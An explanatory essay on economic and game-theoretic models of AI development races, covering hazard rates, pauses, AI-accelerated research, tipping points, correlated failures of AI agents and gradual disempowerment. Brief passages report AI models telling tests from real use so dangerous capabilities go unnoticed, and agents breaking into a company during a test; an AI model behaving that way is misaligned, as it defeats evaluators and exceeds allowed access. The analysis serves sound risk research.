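# How Rapid AI Progress Could Produce Sudden Catastrophe: Economic Models, Evidence and Policy Levers

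## The question and the economic tools it needs

A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and their leaders say publicly that the technology carries grave risks. Economists and game theorists study this competition with mathematical models. In a typical model, a few firms or states choose how fast to build and how much care to take, each acting in its own interest. These choices often lead to a catastrophe that none of the participants wanted.

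In this work, a catastrophe is an event that permanently ends, or nearly ends, the payoffs of everyone in the model. This is narrower than ordinary usage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, counts several million deaths as catastrophic, but such an event would not qualify in most of the economic models, because the firms and nearly all their customers would survive.

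### What two chief executives said at Davos

On 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the rival AI labs Google DeepMind and Anthropic, shared a stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). According to the Forum's machine-made transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society can get the change right, and added that this "would require some coordination". Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, but said he would rather have the five to ten years that Hassabis expected.

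The moderator replied that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

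*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theory paper that opens with these remarks, adds another from Hassabis. When asked whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to stop too, he said "I think so." The paper and The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI* both credit Amodei with saying that a slower pace would be better for the world, but the Forum's transcript attributes that line to Hassabis. Speech recognition can confuse speakers, and both men had already said much the same thing, so the discrepancy matters little.

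So two of the most powerful people in the industry wanted a slower pace, and neither could bring it about alone. A company that slows by itself falls behind, and someone else may build the technology at nearly the same date. In September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Economists say firms are racing when each develops at the speed that is best for itself given the competition. The question is why people who would prefer a slower pace race anyway.

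### Externalities, public goods and contests

In a hypothetical example, one more month of development adds $500 million to a firm's value and carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that wipes out every firm. If the firm is worth $30 billion, its expected loss is $300 million, so it goes ahead. But a rival worth the same amount also has an expected loss of $300 million and has no say in the decision. The two firms' combined expected loss is therefore $600 million, which exceeds the $500 million gain even without counting harm to the public.

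An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores. The firm in the example still considers the danger to itself. At a 2 percent chance, its own expected loss would be $600 million and it would stop, but that is too late.

Safety has the same problem in reverse. When one lab pays for research that makes catastrophe less likely, every other lab gets the protection too, and so does everyone else. Nobody can shut them out of it, and one person's protection leaves no less for the next. Economists call something with these two properties a public good, and private buyers tend to supply too little of it, since the buyer bears the whole cost and collects a fraction of the benefit. (This does not cover all safety work. A lab that makes its product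 more reliable sells more of the product, and needs no outside encouragement to do so.)

The pull in the other direction comes from the contest, a competition for a prize in which being ahead raises the odds of winning. In one of their examples Fudenberg and Koh use a standard formula for how two firms split the prize. If the firms' technology levels are x₁ and x₂, the first firm's share is

e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂)).

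The number γ measures how strongly the split of the prize favours the leader. At γ = 0 each firm gets half, whatever it does. With a lead of one unit, the leader takes 73 percent at γ = 1, 88 percent at γ = 2 and over 99 percent at γ = 5. When γ is higher, a firm loses more by easing off while the two are level. But a firm that is already far behind can lose less by easing off, because another month of work would win back almost nothing.

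Nobody knows how large γ is for AI. Much depends on whether AI systems will soon build their own successors without human help, which Hassabis called an unknown at Davos. If they do, a small lead might become decisive.

### Two games that look alike

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone. Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or pause, and each lab scores the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are again invented, and only one differs between the two games.

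| Choices of lab A and lab B | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A pauses, B races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, lab A does better by racing whatever lab B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both paused.

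In the coordination game, A still wants to race if B races. But if B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, because pausing gives it a payoff of 3 and racing gives it 2. There are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. Labs can get stuck in the bad equilibrium, racing just because each expects the other to race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's account, greater danger would turn the 4 into a 2. While the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. The "only if" comes from their assumption that the danger depends on the leading firm's technology, so a firm that stops alone gives up profit but still faces the danger from its rival. The same two firms can therefore move from something like a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game as the technology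 becomes more dangerous.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break a promise to pause, so the promise needs penalties behind it. In a coordination game, each side will keep the promise if it believes the other will, so the hard part is giving both sides reason to trust each other. This is why economists are interested in transparency, meaning how quickly and accurately rivals or regulators see what a developer is doing internally.

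Fudenberg and Koh read the Davos remarks as a sign of a coordination game. That may be right, but the remarks are weaker evidence than they look. Joint pausing beats joint racing in both columns of the table, so a chief executive in either game could honestly say he would like everyone to slow down. Hassabis's "I think so" is stronger evidence because he was asked what he would do if the others paused, although advocating a pause is not the same as stopping. Amodei's worry about enforcement sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least between the United States and China. But he talked about his rivalry with Hassabis as if a mutual understanding would be enough, so different pairs of rivals may be in different games.

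In both games, economists would call racing by everyone an emergent result, meaning a collective outcome that nobody chose, because each lab picks only its own speed. (AI researchers also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that turn up in a system without its makers having planned them.) This can happen even when no lab is reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms take excessive risks even though they are patient and have no special taste for gambling.

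### Hazard rates, and what a pause does to them

The table leaves out time, which is needed to describe danger that builds up over months. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. (Risk managers use "hazard" differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines it as a potential source of harm.) Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H).

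If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. The difference is trivial over one year, but over ten years at the same rate H is 1.2, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1, and the formula gives about 70 percent.

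Hazard also lowers the value of future profits to a firm. Economists assume that people discount later payoffs, meaning they value them less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar ten years away is worth about 37 cents today, and a steady profit of $1 a year forever is worth $10. If there is also a permanent hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the firm has to discount at 20 percent, because each future dollar is both late and uncertain to arrive. The same stream of profit is then worth $5. A firm that discounts the future less has more to lose from catastrophe, because it places more value on later profits.

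Whether slowing AI development reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some risks, such as asteroid strikes, come from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulate for as long as it lasts. Others are concentrated during or just after a risky event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent system. Applied to AI development, this distinction separates a state hazard, the danger from having a system of a given capability in existence, from a step hazard, the danger from building a more capable one.

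Suppose that building the next system adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard if a lab does it today, and 0.04 if the lab first spends a year on safety work. If there is no other danger, the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 9.5 percent to 3.9 percent. Now suppose that the world also faces a background state hazard of 1 percent a month, which the next system would end, say by defending against misuse of older systems. The year of waiting then adds 0.12, which brings the total hazard with the pause to 0.16. The pause now raises the probability of catastrophe from 9.5 percent to nearly 15 percent.

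But that depends heavily on the next system ending the background danger. If the danger would continue regardless, it accumulates with or without the pause, and the pause helps again. If the more capable system is itself more dangerous to have around, a pause reduces the step hazard and also postpones the extra state hazard. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over which of these cases applies.

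If labs take the same steps in half the time, and each step is as dangerous as before, the hazard rate doubles but lasts half as long, so H does not change. The catastrophe would come sooner but be no more likely. Speed raises the total step hazard when it makes the steps more dangerous, most obviously by outpacing safety work. This is the case for pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

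Fudenberg and Koh mostly assume pure step hazard. In their main model, danger comes only from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops for good keeps its profits, and no new danger arises once both firms have stopped. This assumption favors stopping about as much as any could. They acknowledge at the end of the paper that some of their conclusions reverse under a lasting state hazard.

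### From patent races to AI races

Economic models of AI races build on work on patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who studied how the number and type of competitors affect the speed of research when each firm makes a single investment choice. Reinganum (1982) let firms vary their effort over time, but on a plan fixed in advance. Fudenberg and three co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) then modeled firms that watch and respond to each other, and so can leapfrog a rival, rush to pre-empt it, or give up when they fall behind. A firm that loses a patent race misses the prize and loses the money it spent, and the usual social concern is waste. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added the possibility of disaster by having AI developers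 choose how much safety to give up for speed, though in their model everyone moves once and nobody can react. Newer models combine this danger with rivals who watch and respond to each other, in order to study how far they push a dangerous technology before they stop.

### What the evidence can show

No AI catastrophe of the size in these models has happened, so nobody can check a predicted probability against a historical record, and the available evidence can only be indirect.

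A theoretical proof shows that a result follows from its assumptions. If two sensible firms race to disaster in a model, then disaster does not require stupidity or malice. But the proof does not show how likely disaster is in the real world, and small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result, as happened in the pause example when the next system was no longer a cure.

Calibrated simulation sets a model's parameters using data or expert surveys. It estimates the size of effects as well as their direction, and shows which inputs matter most. But the most important input, the hazard rate, is usually someone's opinion, and running the simulation many times does not make that opinion more accurate.

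Laboratory experiments put people, or AI systems standing in for them, into a simplified race and record what they do. They can show whether players behave as the equilibrium predicts and whether changing the rules changes their behavior. But they cannot reproduce the stakes of a real race, because a volunteer loses only a few dollars in a simulated disaster, while a chief executive has investors and a foreign rival to think about.

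Observing the companies shows how the actual decision-makers behave with real stakes, but there are only a few companies, we cannot observe how the same companies would have acted under different incentives, and much of the information comes from the companies themselves. The evidence also lags. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. The report also found that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

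## How fast progress can turn into sudden, large harm

A six-month delay in getting evidence does little harm if the danger is growing slowly, but if the danger doubles every four months, most of it can arise during the delay. Steady doubling is the simplest way for AI progress to end in a sudden catastrophe, but feedback within AI research, tipping points and systems that fail together can also cause one.

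### Danger that doubles

Suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to capability, and that capability doubles every four months. Call the hazard that builds up in the first four months one unit. The next four months add two units, the four after that add another four, and so on. Over 24 months the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 units.

The last four months contribute 32 of the 63 units, about half, and the last eight contribute 48, about three quarters. The curve has no jump, but someone living through the two years would find the end very different from the beginning. Hazard is similarly concentrated late in Gan's calibrated model of a race between three labs.

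If one unit is 0.002, the probability of catastrophe is 1.4 percent over the first year and 11.8 percent over the full two years. A first year without a catastrophe is poor evidence of safety, because the chance of one is 98.6 percent at this level of danger and would be 99.9 percent if the danger were ten times smaller.

This assumes that protection stands still. Suppose instead that safety work divides the hazard rate by a factor that also grows over time:

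| How fast protection grows | Cumulative hazard after 24 months | Share in the last 4 months | Share in the last 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.126 | 51% | 76% |
| Doubles every 8 months | 0.028 | 33% | 57% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 0.008 | 17% | 33% |

In the bottom row, protection keeps pace with capability, so the hazard rate stays flat. Protection may fall behind, though, if capability grows faster. If labs make the same progress in 12 months while protection still doubles every four, capability grows 64-fold and protection only eightfold. The cumulative hazard is then 0.014 instead of 0.008, even though it builds up over half the time.

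The weak point in the calculation above is the assumption that hazard is proportional to capability, because capability has no natural unit. One common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into a single score. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define capability as the exponential of this score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7, and linear growth on the index becomes exponential growth in capability. They point out that their main result does not depend on this choice of scale, but the calculation above does. If the hazard instead rose by one unit every four months (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), the last eight months would account for about half of the total and the last four for only 29 percent. Nobody has data that could settle which scale the hazard follows.

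### AI that speeds up AI research

The doubling time may also change. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the labs that build them, so better systems could help build the next ones sooner. If the doubling time stays at four months, capability doubles six times in two years and reaches 64 times its starting level. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, capability doubles almost nine times and reaches about 415 times its starting level. If each takes 10 percent longer, capability doubles about five times, reaching about 30 times its starting level.

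Which of these happens depends on whether AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given capability. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is self-sustaining if

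d + (a × b) > 1.

Here d is the elasticity of the flow of new improvements to the efficiency already reached. It is below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where each discovery makes the next harder to find. The other two terms form a loop, in which a is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency and b is the elasticity of new improvements to capability. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless labs keep adding people and chips. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if it is above 1, the growth rate rises.

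To estimate the condition numerically, they rearrange it so that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Judging by past models, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 7 points. To keep up the pace the next year without new people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 percent.

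The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. At that rate, research effort would a little less than double, but it would need to triple. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough, though they seem to be strengthening.

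That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process. Changing only that number lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. The paper describes the calculation as very rough.

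An acceleration can also start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Shortages of data, chips for experiments, or human judgment about which experiments to run could also limit progress. Some new algorithms work well only on very large training runs, so finding them quickly helps little until a lab has enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven "growth spurts" rather than one smooth takeoff.

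More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

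Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

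A doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because labs are still adding people and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to the reproduction number for infections. It is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later, though a lab can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1.

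People interpret METR's finding in opposite ways. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. (She works at METR but did not work on the report.) The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, lists more modest explanations, including a one-time jump and training that targets the tests. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. METR's finding is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but Cotra's conclusion depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, which nobody has measured.

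### Fast in the lab, slower in the economy

Many economists who expect rapid progress in AI do not expect the economy to grow as quickly. Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI capabilities are already exploding. Yet they consider annual economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

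One argument is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise output. Suppose a product takes one hour of computer work and one hour of manual work. If AI does the computer work for free, every worker can move to the manual work, and output doubles. Improving the AI further doesn't raise output, because each product still needs an hour of manual work. A doubling over 15 years amounts to growth of 4.7 percent a year.

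Explosive growth would require many conditions to hold at once. Moll and Imas list fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the goods that AI makes cheap, and enough buyers and investors. It would also depend on AI automating research and on avoiding AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.

The economist Charles Jones similarly expects AI to be transformative but to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy to 2030. Growth reaches 15 percent a year only in the paper's extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

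However, bottlenecks do not have to last. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that one growth model with bottlenecks leaves out the strong incentive to direct innovation at them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* warns that modelers who keep adding bottlenecks may be forcing the answer they want. Both points are fair, but the disagreement is mostly about timing, and neither gives an estimate of how quickly firms can automate the tasks that are hardest to automate.

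Slow economic growth offers much less reassurance about harm, because the slowest necessary task holds back production, while an attacker needs only one weakness. An AI system that was excellent at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else would add little to national income but could still do enormous damage. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow areas such as software, where computers can check the answers, than in all areas at once. Even Hanson, who doubts that these gains will soon transform society, grants that one AI far ahead in military and security coding could upset the balance of power, though he thinks this matters much less if many firms sell similar abilities.

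An AI system can also cause harm before it is widely adopted, or even sold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The growth figures are therefore a better guide to how soon AI will make people rich than to how soon it could hurt them.

### Tipping points

A ball resting in a hollow rolls back after a small push. If the ground slowly tilts, the hollow becomes shallower while the ball hardly moves. At a certain tilt, the hollow disappears and the ball rolls into another one some distance away. This is an example of what mathematicians call a fold bifurcation, in which a stable resting point disappears as some condition gradually changes.

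In a standard example the height of the ground at position x is

x⁴/4 − x²/2 − αx,

where α is the tilt. With no tilt there are two hollows, at −1 and +1. Put the ball in the left one and increase α. The ball creeps from −1 to about −0.58, and when α passes 0.385 the left hollow vanishes and the ball ends up near +1.15. Reducing the tilt slightly does not bring it back. The right hollow survives until α falls to −0.385, so undoing the jump takes a far larger change than the one that set it off.

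*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies this picture to AI. The position might measure how far a system's behavior has drifted from what its designers intended, and α might be its computing power, its autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. α fluctuates at random, and damage is close to zero when it is below the threshold and large when it is above. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, a system whose average α is three standard deviations below the threshold has a 0.13 percent chance of being above it at any given moment. At one standard deviation below, the chance is 16 percent, more than a hundred times higher. In both cases, there may be little recorded harm before the first crossing.

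Perrier also claims that the damage has a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of a loss cuts its probability only by some fixed factor, so a few enormous losses can account for most of the average. The proof does not support this claim, because it relies on an assumption that the paper's own worked example contradicts. The proof assumes that the system's shift becomes infinite right at the threshold, which would make the narrowest crossing the most damaging. In the example, the shift starts at zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a narrow crossing does almost no damage and an enormous loss needs an enormous overshoot. Under the paper's damage formula, the losses then have a heavy tail only if α already had one.

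The tilted ground is enough to cause a sudden jump, which can be disastrous even without a heavy tail. It is less clear whether any real AI system behaves like the ball. Perrier offers no data and doesn't specify what α stands for. A system near a fold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists look for this slowdown as a warning sign, and they know which lake or forest to watch, but nobody has identified the variable to watch for AI.

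If such thresholds exist, a regulator who waits for visible harm would act too late. *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, makes the related argument that lawmakers focus on immediate, familiar harms from AI and neglect rare ones that could affect a whole society.

### Systems that fail together

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost and regained hundreds of billions of dollars in about half an hour. In a joint report, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced this "Flash Crash" to computer programs reacting to one another. Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

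High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly tried to get rid of them, mostly by selling to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few real buyers were left. As prices fell, automated systems elsewhere paused or withdrew, and some shares briefly sold for a penny.

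An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and within about 20 minutes most prices had recovered. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund's program followed its instructions exactly. The crash came from a feedback loop between programs that each made some sense alone. How much each party contributed is still in dispute. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had added to the selling. The case is limited as a model for catastrophe because a five-second pause stopped the fall and the exchanges could reverse the worst trades. A comparable cascade would be far worse if nobody could pause it or undo its effects.

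In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study that possibility for AI agents, which take actions instead of only making predictions. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but they write in their own names. They focus on what happens when many firms build their agents on the same underlying model.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year, and a year with 50 failures practically never happens. If all 1,000 rely on one model that has a 1 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but no firm fails in 99 years out of 100 and every firm fails in the other. Adding a thousand more firms that use the same model does not spread the risk.

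Failures can also pass from one agent to the next. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to two in total. The total rises to ten if the average is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. Above 1, the cascade can run through a large part of the network. A small increase in how closely agents depend on each other can therefore have a large effect if the average is already near 1, and very little effect if it is far below. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents may defer to one another more under stress, which makes them fail together even without a shared fault.

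They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single model in advance. For irreversible harm, this conclusion follows largely from their assumption that no review can catch the harmful action in time. That assumption is false where a human can delay a large payment for an hour. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call calibration to real data the central open problem. A shared model might also be better tested than the thousand models it replaces, so that firms exchange frequent small failures for a rare large one. That may be worthwhile if the financial system can recover from the large failure, but not if the failure brings it down.

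The philosopher Adam Bales extends this reasoning beyond a single market with a "polycrisis" model of AI risk. A polycrisis is a set of crises that feed into each other and together do more damage than they would separately. For example, AI-assisted attacks might hit banks while job losses are cutting tax revenue and fake videos are making official announcements hard to believe. Each problem would be manageable alone, but the response to each depends on institutions that the others are weakening. Such scenarios are easy to make up, however, and one crisis can also dampen another. A recession, for instance, might cut off money for new data centers and slow AI development. The model describes how a polycrisis could happen, but without estimates of how strongly the crises affect each other, it can't be used to work out how likely one is.

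### The slow route

Catastrophe might also happen gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many small, individually reasonable decisions to let AI do more of the work. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, much of the pressure to look after human interests fades. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, for instance, has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous or listen to them.

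This argument fits quite well with the moderate growth that Moll and Imas expect, as long as people's share of the work keeps shrinking. It does not depend on self-sustaining acceleration, a tipping point or a crash. Korinek and colleagues track a related measure, labor's share of national income, which falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 in their extreme scenario. That would be a huge change, but an economy that pays 45 percent of its income to workers still depends heavily on them.

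People also have votes, property and legal rights, and a decline over decades would give them many chances to object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same process could weaken these defenses, because AI would also shape politics and culture, and a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. No society has yet been able to do without most of its people's labor, so how much protection would remain is a matter of judgment. A hazard rate doesn't fit this case well because it assumes that catastrophe strikes at a particular moment, and a gradual decline may have no such moment.

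## Why rivals cut safety in one-shot race models

One-shot models offer the simplest explanations of why a lab might skimp on safety even when it can see a sudden catastrophe coming and so has good reason to be careful. In these models, all labs decide how careful to be at the same time, and none can react afterwards.

### A small invented game

Suppose each of n labs picks a speed s between 0 and 1. A lab's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of all the speeds. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − s and causes a disaster otherwise. A lab gets 1 for a safe win and nothing if its own system fails or a rival wins.

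If two labs both choose a speed of 0.1, each has a 1/2 chance of winning and a 90 percent chance that its system is safe, so each has an expected payoff of 0.45. If one lab doubles its speed to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.1, its chance of winning rises to 2/3 and its chance of being safe falls only to 80 percent, so its expected payoff rises to 0.53. Both labs have this incentive to speed up.

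To find where this stops, write R for the combined speed of a lab's rivals. The lab's expected payoff is s(1 − s)/(s + R), which is highest when

(1 − 2s)(s + R) = s(1 − s).

In a symmetric equilibrium every lab picks the same speed, so R = (n − 1)s. The condition becomes n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s, which gives

s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The chance of disaster is also s, because the winner has the same speed as everyone else. It is 33 percent with two labs, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five, and it approaches 50 percent as more labs join. With two labs, each expects 0.33, but each could have expected 0.45 if both had stayed at a speed of 0.1.

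The chance of disaster depends heavily on the rule that a lab gets nothing if a rival wins, because a rival's disaster is then no worse for the lab than a rival's success. If a lab instead gets half the value when a rival wins safely, the two-lab equilibrium speed falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster falls from 33 to 20 percent.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

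A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 10, dropping all precautions seldom changes the winner, because it adds only one point to a team's score.

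How much risk the teams take depends on what they know. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. On the other side, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of δ. The gain and the loss balance when

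safety level = μ / (n × enmity),

with a maximum of 1. For two bitter enemies with μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams the chance is 80 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. Each team's equilibrium safety level is its capability divided by [1 + enmity × (n − 1)], again capped at 1.

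If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. For example, the leader might be 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a nearly 30 percent chance of success to losing. The leader can only prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 20 percent.

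For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing, and public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high. At μ = 4, teams with private knowledge cut safety only when they are weak, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the top two teams only need to be close, which happens more often. The last row shows the reverse. Armstrong and colleagues point out that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

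Adding teams usually increases the chance of disaster. It has the opposite effect when knowledge is private and μ is high, because the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. But at that enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the chance of disaster is already down to about 2.5 percent.

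In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the no-knowledge case, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Today's labs know a lot about their own systems, so the practical choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public. The result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against letting outsiders inspect safety precautions.

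### When knowing about rivals calms the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, shows that the result about public knowledge depends on how decisive the race is. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. The paper instead uses the contest formula from the first section and scores each team by its capability minus its safety level, so a small lead settles the race only if γ is very high.

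Labs that learn they are far apart compete less, since cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, while labs that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. When γ is very high, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found. As γ falls, the first effect becomes stronger and public knowledge becomes the safer of the two. This is because a lab that doesn't know where its rivals stand can never rule out a close race, so it keeps taking risks even when it is far ahead or far behind.

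This comparison averages over all possible capability gaps between labs, but a regulator deciding whether to publish capability results faces one particular gap. If the labs are equally capable, publishing the results could make things worse, even in a race where openness helps on average.

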